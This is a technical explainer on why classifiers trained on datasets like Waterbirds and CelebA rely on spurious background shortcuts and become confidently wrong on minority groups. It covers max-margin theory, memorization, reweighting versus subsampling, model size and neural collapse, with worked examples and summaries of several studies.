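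Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to photos, because pixel values have a fixed range. Minority images are also not far from the training data in the relevant sense. A waterbird on land combines a type of bird and background that both occur in the training set, and 56 training images contain the same combination. Hein and colleagues reduce overconfidence by training networks to be uncertain about images of random noise, which look nothing like a waterbird in a forest.

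### Scale does not determine which images are wrong

Increasing the scale of the logits makes every prediction more confident, whether right or wrong. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats this scale as a confounder when comparing how well different networks' confidence matches their accuracy, and removes it with temperature scaling.

Scaling up a two-class classifier's weights doesn't change how it ranks its predictions by confidence, so this growth can't explain why worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell as Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold. That result depends on the direction of the weights. If the core part in the worked example were 3 and the shortcut part were 2, the minority image would score +1, and the same growth in scale would make the classifier increasingly confident in the correct label.

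## Why does the widest margin lie along the shortcut?

Training with cross-entropy gradually turns a classifier's weights towards the max-margin direction. The shortcut can dominate that direction even when the core feature alone would classify every training image correctly. In Waterbirds, for example, the bird determines the label, so a classifier that ignored the background could also drive the training loss to zero. Puli and colleagues study why ordinary training doesn't find that classifier, using a linear task simple enough to work through by hand.

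### A large input needs little weight

Suppose a linear classifier has only two inputs. The core input equals the label, +1 or −1. The shortcut input is 10 times as large and, for now, always has the same sign as the label. The max-margin classifier has the shortest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

| Classifier | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Squared length of weights | Margin when the shortcut is reversed |
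|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Shortcut only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Max-margin | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | −0.98 |

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that when every shortcut agrees with the label, the max-margin solution of a linear model gives each input a weight proportional to its size. Each input's contribution to the score is therefore proportional to the square of its size. A shortcut 10 times as large as the core feature contributes 100 times as much, and using the core feature alone would require weights with about 100 times the squared length for the same margin. To contribute five times as much, as in the worked example with +1 and ±5, a shortcut only has to be about 2.2 times as large.

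This calculation no longer holds once the training set contains even one minority example. The core weight plus 10 times the shortcut weight must still be at least 1, and now the core weight minus 10 times the shortcut weight must be at least 1 too. Adding the two conditions shows that the core weight must be at least 1, so the shortest solution gives the shortcut zero weight. The result is the same whether minority examples are 40% of the data or one in a million.

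If the shortcut otherwise always agrees with the label, a single example whose core feature contradicts its label makes the max-margin classifier ignore the core feature completely. In a simulation by Alavi, one such mislabeled example among 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, when the classifier fitted it.

Waterbirds has 240 minority training images, so the two-input calculation predicts that a max-margin classifier would ignore the background. Yet real classifiers rely on shortcuts in such cases, a puzzle that Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The two-input task must therefore leave out something important.

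### Adding noise to the task

What Puli and colleagues add is noise. Each example in their task has *d* inputs:

- The core input equals the label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The shortcut input is +*B* or −*B*, and its sign matches the label with a fixed probability.
- The other *d* − 2 inputs are independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, unrelated to the label.

The noise represents everything unique to one image, such as the exact arrangement of the leaves. It can't help classify new examples, but a classifier can use it to recognize individual training examples.

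A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. The examples had *d* = 300, *B* = 10 and a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time. On test data where the shortcut matched only 10% of the time, the classifier's accuracy was below 40%, and it was still worse than guessing after 50,000 passes through the training data. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units also scored below 40% on a version with 100 inputs and 3,000 training examples, although its training loss fell below 10^−10.

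Simplicity bias doesn't explain this result, because the core feature and the shortcut are both linear. The gradient starvation theorem doesn't cover it either. Puli and colleagues note that the theorem assumes training examples barely overlap, but here two examples with the same label and shortcut value overlap heavily.

### How noise makes exceptions cheap

We can estimate by hand how much memorizing the minority examples increases the squared length of the weights. In a space with many dimensions, random noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about *d*. The classifier can therefore raise the margin of one minority example by adding weight along that example's noise vector, with little effect on the others. Raising the margins of all *k* minority examples in the training set by *ν* adds about *ν*²*k*/*d* to the squared length of the weights.

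A classifier that uses only the shortcut and noise needs a shortcut weight of 1/*B*. This gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1, so the noise has to add 2 to each minority margin. The squared lengths are then

core only: 1

shortcut and noise: about 1/*B*² + 4*k*/*d*

With *B* = 10 and 100 noise inputs for every minority example, the second figure is 0.05, a twentieth of the first.

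The best classifier mixes all three. If *s* is the shortcut's contribution to a majority example's margin, the core feature has to contribute 1 − *s* and the noise has to add 2*s* to each minority margin. The squared length is smallest when *s* = 1/(1 + *q*), where *q* = 1/*B*² + 4*k*/*d*. The table uses *B* = 10 and ignores small overlaps between noise vectors:

| Inputs per minority example (*d*/*k*) | Core part | Shortcut part | Average margin of a new minority example | New minority examples classified correctly |
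|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise inputs | 1 | 0 | +1 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | +0.15 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.42 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.90 | about 0% |

A new minority example has different noise from the training examples, so the memorized correction doesn't help it. In the last row, its average margin is almost as far below zero as the smallest training margin is above zero. When training has scaled up the weights enough to make the smallest training margin 6, the new example's margin averages −5.4, which means 99.6% confidence in the wrong label.

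### The theorem and its constants

Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut part exceeds the core part in the max-margin classifier if three conditions hold:

- Fewer than a tenth of the training examples are minority examples.
- There are enough inputs for each minority example, with *d* at least *C*₁*k* log(3*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples.
- The shortcut is large enough, with *B* greater than *C*₂√(*d*/*k*).

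*C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. For large enough training sets, the result holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*) over the random draw of the data.

The proof compares the shortest classifier that relies more on the shortcut with the shortest one that relies at least as much on the core feature. For the first, it constructs the classifier described above, which uses the shortcut and the noise. Its noise weights are a multiple of the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. These weights raise the minority margins in proportion to *d* but disturb the majority margins only in proportion to √*d*, so with enough dimensions the gain is larger than the disturbance. When *d*/*k* and *B* are large, this classifier's squared length is close to 4*k*/*d*.

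The core-heavy classifier can also use the shortcut and the noise, so comparing with a squared length of 1 would be unfair. The proof instead uses convex duality, a technique for finding a lower bound on the minimum in a minimization problem. It shows that classifiers that rely on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut need a squared length of at least about 10*k*/*d*, more than twice what the shortcut-heavy classifier needs.

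The max-margin classifier therefore gets at most half of new minority examples right. On the minority training examples, the other two inputs together favor the wrong label, so the noise must outweigh them.

A corollary shows that the theorem can hold without overparameterization, when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples, unlike in the earlier analysis by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues. Adding data therefore doesn't remove the problem if minority examples remain rare enough.

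However, the constants in the proof are very large. Its formulas give a *C*₁ of about 5.6 million, so with 1,000 training examples the theorem requires about 45 million inputs for each minority example. The corollary requires more than 100 million training examples even if only one of them belongs to the minority. The simulation has about three inputs per minority example, far fewer than the theorem requires. The theorem proves that the effect exists, but it doesn't establish whether the effect should appear in a dataset the size of Waterbirds. The hand estimate suggests that far fewer inputs are enough.

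Penalizing large weights doesn't solve the problem in this task. In a version with 800 inputs, a very small weight decay raised accuracy on the reversed test data to about 50%, but larger penalties lowered accuracy below what it was with no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weights favors the shortcut because the shortcut produces a large margin with little weight.

### Two ways a rare exception can fail to correct the classifier

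Nagarajan and colleagues had earlier given a more general version of the argument about length, without assuming Gaussian noise. They trained max-margin classifiers to separate images of the handwritten digits 0–4 from images of 5–9, and found that the weights had to be longer when there were more training images. Fitting a small minority group through the core features therefore takes shorter weights than fitting the whole training set that way, a difference they call a *geometric skew*. The max-margin classifier can use the shortcut for the majority group and the core features only for the minority group.

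Let *r* be the length needed for the minority group divided by the length needed for the whole set, using core features only. For a shortcut input of +1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

1 − 2√*r* ≤ shortcut weight ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If *r* is 0.01, the shortcut weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin of 1 by at least 1.6, to −0.6 or less. If *r* is 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25, and the same reversal leaves the margin at 0.5 or more. The lower limit on the weight is not useful once *r* exceeds 0.25, so the theorem is most informative when the minority group is either tiny or nearly as hard to fit as the whole set. As the correlation on the digits rose from 50% to 100%, the classifier's accuracy on images with a reversed shortcut fell steadily, as the argument predicts.

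Nagarajan and colleagues also found that a shortcut can influence training even when the max-margin classifier ignores it. In the two-input task, the first training steps treat all examples almost equally, so the majority pushes up the shortcut weight. Later steps could correct this, but by then the examples have large margins and so little influence. They call this a *statistical skew* because it depends on how many examples are in each group, not on where the examples lie.

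If the shortcut and core inputs are equally large and the shortcut matches the label in 95% of examples, the shortcut's contribution to the score settles at ½ log(0.95/0.05), or 1.47, while the core part keeps growing like log *t*. The shortcut's share of the score therefore shrinks like 1/log *t*, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the best shortcut part also approaches 1.47 as the core part grows.

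Without noise, a statistical skew can't make the classifier misclassify minority examples indefinitely. Once the core part exceeds 1.47, the classifier gets every minority example right, though with a smaller margin than the majority examples.

To test for the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image in a set, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, so any extra reliance on the shortcut must come from how the network trains. Networks trained on the unbalanced set did rely more on the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

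Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem establishes that the shortcut gets a positive weight, but that doesn't mean minority examples will be misclassified. In one run of the linear task with 200 inputs, the classifier gave the shortcut some weight and still classified every test example correctly. Puli and colleagues' later theorem separates the core feature from the noise and identifies cases where the shortcut outweighs the core feature, so most new minority examples are misclassified.

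### How close does training get to the widest margin?

The errors in the simulation of the linear task may come from slow training as well as from the max-margin direction. The simulation had about 100 minority examples and 300 inputs, or three inputs per minority example. In the table's row for that ratio, the core part is slightly larger than the shortcut part, and the max-margin classifier gets about 62% of new minority examples right, but the trained classifier in the simulation got only about 30% right.

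A statistical skew could account for the difference. The shortcut input is 10 times as large as the core input, so changing its weight by the same amount has 10 times the effect on the score. With 90% agreement, the first training step raises the shortcut part of the score 80 times as much as the core part. By the time the model has used the noise to fit the exceptions, little training signal remains to reverse this imbalance. If the skew explains the difference, the experiment shows that ordinary training favors the shortcut, but not that maximizing the margin is the only reason.

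Real networks are also far from the limit, as the last-layer experiment by Hill and colleagues showed. They also tested whether a group's smallest margin on the held-out data used for retraining predicts its test accuracy. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.29 for the Waterbirds groups and between 0.46 and 0.53 for the CelebA groups, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures are rough because there were only three training runs per dataset. A network could still move toward the max-margin direction without reaching it, and *Position* cites Lyu and Li's experiments on small image networks as evidence of such a trend.

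A wide margin does not always favor the shortcut. Whether it does depends on which examples lie closest to the boundary. Hill and colleagues cite a theorem by Chaudhuri and colleagues that, for some data distributions, the max-margin classifier approaches the best possible worst-group accuracy as the dataset grows.

Results on CelebA provide some indirect evidence that limiting the growth of margins matters in practice. Puli and colleagues compared two ERM runs, and the one with a larger learning rate and weight decay had a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, about 20 points higher than the other. At that run's best point, after 13 passes through the data, the average loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups, whereas in the other run the minority group had a higher loss than the majority. They think that the larger settings make training too unstable to maximize the margin.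 But these settings can affect much else, including which features the network learns, so the comparison can't isolate the role of the margin.

### Shortcut reliance under squared loss

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that maximizing the margin isn't the only cause, because networks still rely on the shortcut when the loss function doesn't reward large margins. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns of output that a very wide network learns independently of each other, and each has an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it.

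Lim and colleagues analyze a linear network trained on clustered data, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. They prove that the directions of the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

More importantly for the dispute about margins, the imbalance remains after training with squared loss. In the simplest case, the clusters' centers are all at a distance of 1 from the origin and in perpendicular directions. The trained network then gives the center of a cluster a score of

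*π* / (*σ*² + *π*)

towards its true label, where *π* is the cluster's share of the data and *σ*² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that two majority clusters each hold 47.5% of the data and two minority clusters each hold 2.5%:

| Variance within clusters | Score at a majority center | Score at a minority center |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Cluster sizes hardly matter when there is almost no variation within clusters, but with more variation the network fits the minority clusters much less well and misclassifies more of their examples.

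Lim and colleagues also consider cross-entropy with a penalty on large scores. As the penalty grows without limit, the relative weights of the features approach those under squared loss, so even a strong penalty may not remove the preference for the shortcut. They confirm this with a small nonlinear network on four clusters of points in a plane.

Lim and colleagues' evidence from real images is weaker. In a pretrained ResNet-18 then trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut matched the patterns the network learned fastest better than the true labels did. But they chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, which made some match likely. Their proofs cover only linear networks and data made of Gaussian clusters, and they limit their conclusions to clusters whose centers are about equally far from the origin.

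The two analyses reach different conclusions because their assumptions about the core feature differ. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core input is exactly +1 or −1. Squared loss is zero only if every training example gets the same score towards its label. They prove that, with fewer inputs than examples, only a classifier that uses the core feature alone can achieve this, so squared loss would eliminate reliance on the shortcut in their task. In Lim and colleagues' data, every feature varies within its cluster, so no linear classifier can give all examples the same score, and the best compromise favors the larger groups.

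Photographs are closer to the second case, since no two birds look exactly alike. A classifier can therefore prefer a shortcut without maximizing the margin, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, which follows how features compete during training, supports the same conclusion. But squared loss doesn't keep falling as scores grow, so Lim and colleagues' result can more easily explain why a classifier chooses the wrong label than why it gives that label a probability of 99%.

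## How does memorizing the minority images leave new ones confidently wrong?

A network whose score had only a core part of +1 and a shortcut part of ±5 would give every minority image −4, including the ones it trained on. Yet overparameterized networks can classify all of their training images correctly. They do it partly by memorizing details of single images, which adds a third part to the score:

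| Image | Core part | Shortcut part | Memorized part | Score | Probability of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, training | +1 | +5 | 0 | +6 | 99.8% |
| Minority, training | +1 | −5 | +10 | +6 | 99.8% |
| Minority, new | +1 | −5 | 0 | −4 | 1.8% |

The memorized part becomes this large because an image at −4 has about 400 times the training weight of an image at +6, so training keeps raising its score until the two scores are similar. A core part of +11 would also raise the minority training image to +6, and it would carry over to new images. But once memorization has raised the score, the loss is low in every group and little training signal remains to strengthen the core part.

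This network makes no errors on its training images and is 99.8% confident in all four groups, so the −4 shows up only when it is tested on held-out minority images.

### How new minority margins are spread

Memorized details do affect new images, but at random. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the margin of a new minority example is

core weight − *B* × shortcut weight + noise term

where *B* is the size of the shortcut input. A new example's noise has nothing to do with the noise that the classifier memorized, so the noise term is Gaussian with a mean of zero. New minority margins therefore form a bell curve centred on the core part minus the shortcut part. Its standard deviation is the length of the noise weights.

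Half of the margins lie below the centre, however wide the curve is. If the centre is −4, this formula gives at least 98.2% confidence in the wrong label for half of all new minority examples.

The earlier hand estimate of what memorization costs gives the length of the noise weights, and so the width of the curve. With *B* = 10, the max-margin classifier has the worked example's proportions of 1 to 5 when there are about 21 inputs per minority example. The next table shows this case and three others, after training has scaled the smallest training margin up to 6:

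| Inputs per minority example | Average margin of new minority examples | Standard deviation | Wrong label | Wrong label with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.9 | 3.0 | 38% | 15% |
| 10 | −2.5 | 2.7 | 82% | 55% |
| 21 | −4.0 | 2.2 | 97% | 80% |
| 100 | −5.4 | 1.1 | about 100% | 99.8% |

In the first row, the core part outweighs the shortcut part, so without the noise term every new minority example would get the right label. The errors there come from the random effect of memorized details, and the classifier makes some of these errors with high confidence. Memorization can thus do harm both by leaving the shortcut uncorrected and by randomly shifting the scores of new images.

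In the other three rows, accuracy starts below 50%, so by Jones and colleagues' theorem, raising the confidence threshold can only lower that accuracy. Waterbirds is more like the first row because its worst-group accuracy is usually above 50%.

### Larger models and the cost of memorizing

If memorization causes the errors on minority groups, models too small to memorize should do better on those groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in their 2020 study of overparameterization. For CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 networks of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random projections of the features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. In both experiments, they upweighted the minority groups so that each group counted equally in the loss.

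| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Largest networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models large enough to fit all training images | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell on both datasets as the models got larger. The smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, had the highest test error in the large models despite having no training error.

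Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern on artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models no longer did worse when the researchers either replaced the shortcut with uninformative noise or made the groups equal in size.

Their theorem explains the pattern in terms of how many examples a classifier has to memorize. It concerns a linear classifier with one core input, one shortcut input and many noise inputs. Unlike in Puli and colleagues' task, the core input is noisy, with a variance of at least 1 around the label's value of +1 or −1, while the shortcut is nearly noiseless. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 times as many majority examples. With enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier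 then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability.

The proof compares two ways to classify every training example correctly. If *σ*² is the typical squared length of an example's noise vector, the squared lengths of the weights are

shortcut and noise: at most *a* + *b* × (number of minority examples) / *σ*²

core and noise: at least *c* × (number of all examples) / *σ*²

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. A classifier that relies on the shortcut only has to memorize the minority. One that relies on the core input has to memorize every example whose core value is misleading, whichever group it belongs to. With a variance of 1, the core value has the wrong sign in 16% of examples. In a training set of 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples, that means memorizing about 32,000 examples instead of 100. Shorter weights win, so the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut.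 The full proof also covers classifiers that use both inputs.

Waterbirds has 19 majority images for each minority image, far fewer than 2,000, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Puli and colleagues also object that when the core feature is noisy, the shortcut carries real information about the label, so even an ideal predictor would use it.

A predictor can be confidently wrong on minority examples without memorizing anything. Suppose the shortcut is exact and matches the label in 2,000 of 2,001 training examples. It adds 7.6 to the log-odds of the label it favours, while a core feature with variance 1 adds 2 on average to the log-odds of the correct label. On an average minority example, an ideal predictor for that training distribution would give the correct label log-odds of −5.6 and the wrong label a probability of 99.6%. In the theorem, small models achieve a worst-group error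 below 1/4 only because upweighting makes the groups count equally, which removes the shortcut's information. Without upweighting, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group error at every model size.

Both the theorem and the experiments count errors and leave the probabilities unmeasured.

### Why upweighting fails and subsampling works

Upweighting multiplies an image's loss by a constant. To make the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, each has to count about 62 times as much. The loss on an image with a large margin *m* is about e^(−*m*), and

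62 × e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − 4.1))

The upweighted image therefore affects training like an ordinary image whose margin is 4.1 lower, so training raises its margin by about 4.1 to compensate. If memorization is the easiest way to do this, the memorized part in the worked example grows from 10 to about 14, and a new minority image still scores −4. As all margins keep growing, the fixed difference of 4.1 matters less and less, and the weights converge to the same max-margin direction as before.

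A small model can't memorize the minority images, so it must rely more on the bird to reduce the heavy loss on these upweighted images. Strong weight decay has a similar effect on large models, and Sagawa and colleagues found that it lowered their worst-group error but raised their average error.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, observed the failure while training real networks. They balanced classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels, by upweighting the smaller class or sampling it more often. On CelebA and the CivilComments text dataset, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, such as CelebA's 1,387 blond men, whose images the network sees repeatedly. Stopping training at a well-chosen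 time appeared to prevent it.

*Subsampling* discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest. In the example with 100 minority examples, it would keep 100 majority examples. A classifier that relies on the shortcut would still have to memorize 100 examples, now half of the data, while one that relies on the core feature would have to memorize only about 32, so the comparison of weights now favours the core feature.

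Sagawa and colleagues kept just 3.4% of the CelebA training set after subsampling. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with upweighting. Average error was almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Subsampling also reversed the effect of model size, so larger models did better on the worst group. Puli and colleagues caution that a model is more prone to overfit such a small dataset.

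The effect of discarding images depends on which ones are removed. LaBonte and colleagues also tried removing images at random from the larger class, without using group labels. Worst-group accuracy improved on CelebA, where this method keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It fell on Waterbirds, where the method removes about 70% of the landbirds and leaves only about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water.

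### Evidence of memorization in trained networks

The memorized part of an image's score should disappear if the network never trains on that image. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, measure this with a *self-influence score*, which is the probability the network assigns to an image's true label when it has trained on that image minus the probability when it hasn't. In the worked example, a minority image's self-influence score would be 99.8% − 1.8%, or 98 percentage points, and a majority image's would be close to zero.

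Retraining a network once for every image would take too long, so Bayat and colleagues approximated the scores from a trained model. Under ERM on Waterbirds, minority images had higher scores than majority images of the same class. These scores come closer than the other evidence in this section to measuring the memorized part as a probability, but because they are approximate, they can't show that any particular image would drop to 1.8%.

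Bayat and colleagues also tested whether discouraging memorization helps. Their method gets predicted probabilities for each training image from a network that didn't train on it, then adds the logarithms of those probabilities to a second network's logits during training. If the first network relies on the background, majority images start with a low loss and minority images with a high one, so the second network gains little by learning the background too. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, and on Waterbirds the self-influence scores became lower and more even. The method also makes minority images count for more in training, so the gain can't all be credited to reduced memorization.

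*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for where in a network memorization happens. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and switched off up to three of its channels (the filters that make up each layer), choosing those with the largest weights or the largest influence on a group's loss. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups, equivalent to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. Test accuracy stayed relatively stable, which suggests that the network used these channels to fit particular training images. Searching layer by layer, the researchers found such channels in both early and late layers.

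However, this network had memorized only part of its minority images:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water even in training. In both minority groups, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by only 12 or 13 points, so most of the test error rate was already present on the training images. Many minority images may also have had scores near zero, where a disturbance flips the predicted label more easily. The experiment shows that a few channels matter more for minority training images, but it is weaker evidence that memorization is confined to those channels.

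In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to convergence, blurred every training image enough to destroy fine detail, and recorded whether the predicted label changed. The label changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

The three-part score predicts this result if memorization depends on fine detail. Blurring would remove the +10 from memorization and leave the background, so a minority image would fall from +6 towards −4 while a majority image stayed near +6. But blurring also hides the bird, so a network that had classified a minority image by the shape of the bird's beak, without memorizing the image, could change its answer too. Kumar reports the changes for training images only. Blurring new minority images that the network classifies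 correctly would help to separate the two explanations, because the network can't have memorized them.

The blur test can also help find minority images without group labels. Of the 462 images that changed label, 169 (36.6%) were in a minority group. When Kumar retrained the model and sampled the flagged images more often, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. These figures come from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar didn't test other blur strengths.

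### When does memorization do harm?

Neither a shortcut nor memorization has to cause lasting errors on its own. Bayat and colleagues show this with a linear classifier trained on data much like Puli and colleagues', with a strong shortcut that matched the label in 90% of training examples. Without noise inputs, the classifier learned the shortcut first, but the loss on the minority examples then forced it to rely on the core feature, and it classified new minority examples correctly. With noise inputs, it memorized the minority training examples and never shifted to the core feature.

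Bayat and colleagues also prove a theorem for the limit of large datasets and vanishing weight decay. The classifier fits every training example with or without noise inputs. Without them, it also labels new examples correctly, but with many noise inputs and a strong enough shortcut, its label matches the shortcut on almost every new example. They describe these predictions as confident, but the probability that approaches 1 in the theorem is the chance that the label follows the shortcut, not the label's softmax probability.

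A second experiment, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class, shows when memorization is harmless. The true answer was a smooth curve, and random errors in the training labels meant that the curve alone couldn't fit them. The outcome depended on how much detail peculiar to each example the model could use:

- With a little, it learned the curve and used the details to absorb the random errors. Predictions for new examples stayed accurate.
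- With ten times as much, it fitted much of the training data through the details and learned the curve only partly.
- With none, it bent the curve itself to pass through every wrong label and failed on new examples.

Memorizing a CelebA photo with a wrong hair label would be harmless, because the model would otherwise have to learn something false about hair to fit it. A photo of a waterbird on land is labeled correctly, and the model could learn to predict that label from the bird. Memorizing this photo does harm because training then no longer pushes the model to learn the bird's features.

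### Do larger models do worse on minority groups?

Later work disputes that bigger networks do worse on minority groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and text networks of many depths and widths with plain ERM until they fitted nearly all the training data. Increasing the size never hurt accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. On CelebA, size made little difference, and networks trained from random weights neither improved nor got worse as size increased.

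This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that large models did worse than small ones that benefited from upweighting, because Pham and colleagues didn't use upweighting. But their result does show that more capacity to memorize doesn't always mean more minority errors. A plausible reason is that larger pretrained networks start with better core features. If the core part were +4 instead of +1, the network would need a memorized part of only +7 to lift a minority training image to +6. A new minority image would then score −1, which means 73% confidence in the wrong label instead of 98.2%.

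LaBonte and colleagues found that the effect of network size on worst-group accuracy depends on how the classes are balanced. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With the right balancing method for each dataset, larger networks usually had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among those that fit all the training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing the size made no difference or lowered accuracy on the worst group. When they added class balancing to Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments, larger networks gained much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend with size.

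Theoretical results also disagree. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) prove that larger models always reduce minority error in a regression task, using a model that resembles a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer. They first analyzed an ordinary linear model, in which greater size could increase minority error, but set it aside because it didn't match published experiments. Their task also has no shortcut like the one in Waterbirds. Majority and minority inputs look the same and differ only in how the answer depends on them, so the result is weak evidence about cases where the background points to the wrong label.

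The most recent comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 models that match images with text, without training them further. Overall, larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA. But when models differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 0.56 points lower on CelebA and 4.22 points lower on UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, even though they averaged 2.63 points higher on ImageNet. The UrbanCars results varied widely, and the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. Because none of these models was fitted to the benchmarks' minority training images, memorizing those images can't explain their errors.

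## Does late training erase the differences between groups within a class?

A network that has memorized its minority training images can give them the same scores as majority images. If training continues, it may also give them the same *features*, the numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the final linear layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that late in training, the features of all training images in a class converge towards a single point. They call this *neural collapse*. If the majority group mostly determines that point, collapse might help explain why new minority images get the wrong label with high confidence.

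### The four parts of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same number of images in every class. They trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, long after the networks had begun to classify nearly every training image correctly. Four changes occurred together in this late phase:

- The features of each class shrank towards their average, the *class mean*.
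- The class means moved to equal distances from their common center and spread as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two approaches 96.4 degrees.
- The last layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's decisions came to follow a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

With two classes, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, the second property holds automatically, because two points are always equally far from their midpoint and in opposite directions. The first property is the one that could erase the differences between groups. Researchers usually measure it with a quantity called NC1, which compares the variation within classes to the spacing between class means. For two classes it works out to

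NC1 = 2*v* / *d*²

where *d* is the distance between the class means and *v* is the average variance within a class along the line that joins them. NC1 approaches zero as the classes collapse.

### From class points to confident errors

Hill and colleagues proposed that collapse biases the last layer because majority images dominate the class means. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, suppose the 1,057 waterbirds on water score +6 and the 56 waterbirds on land score −4 before the network memorizes them. The class average is then +5.5, only 0.5 below the majority's score.

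To explain high confidence as well, the hypothesis has to go further. Suppose the landbird mean lies at −1 on a line, the waterbird mean lies at +1, and the score for "waterbird" is six times an image's position. Once the training images have collapsed, the network gives the true label a probability of 99.8% in all four groups. The table shows three new waterbirds on land, first at their own positions and then moved to the nearest class mean:

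| New waterbird on land | Position | Score for "waterbird" | Probability of "landbird" | Probability of "landbird" at the nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong | −0.67 | −4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Barely wrong | −0.1 | −0.6 | 64.6% | 99.8% |
| Barely right | +0.1 | +0.6 | 35.4% | 0.2% |

If new images collapsed too, the classifier would become as confident in its narrow mistakes as in its correct answers. By contrast, as scores grow, an image near the boundary keeps a moderate probability for a long time. Collapse adds little confidence when an image was already clearly misclassified.

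Collapse of the training images alone can't produce the last column, because in a collapsed network the minority training images are at the correct class mean. The hypothesis also requires that new minority images end up very close to the wrong class mean because their features follow the background.

The margins that Jones and colleagues measured varied widely, and accuracy changed gradually as the confidence threshold rose. If every new image had landed on one of two points with equal confidence, raising the threshold would not have changed a group's accuracy until it excluded every prediction.

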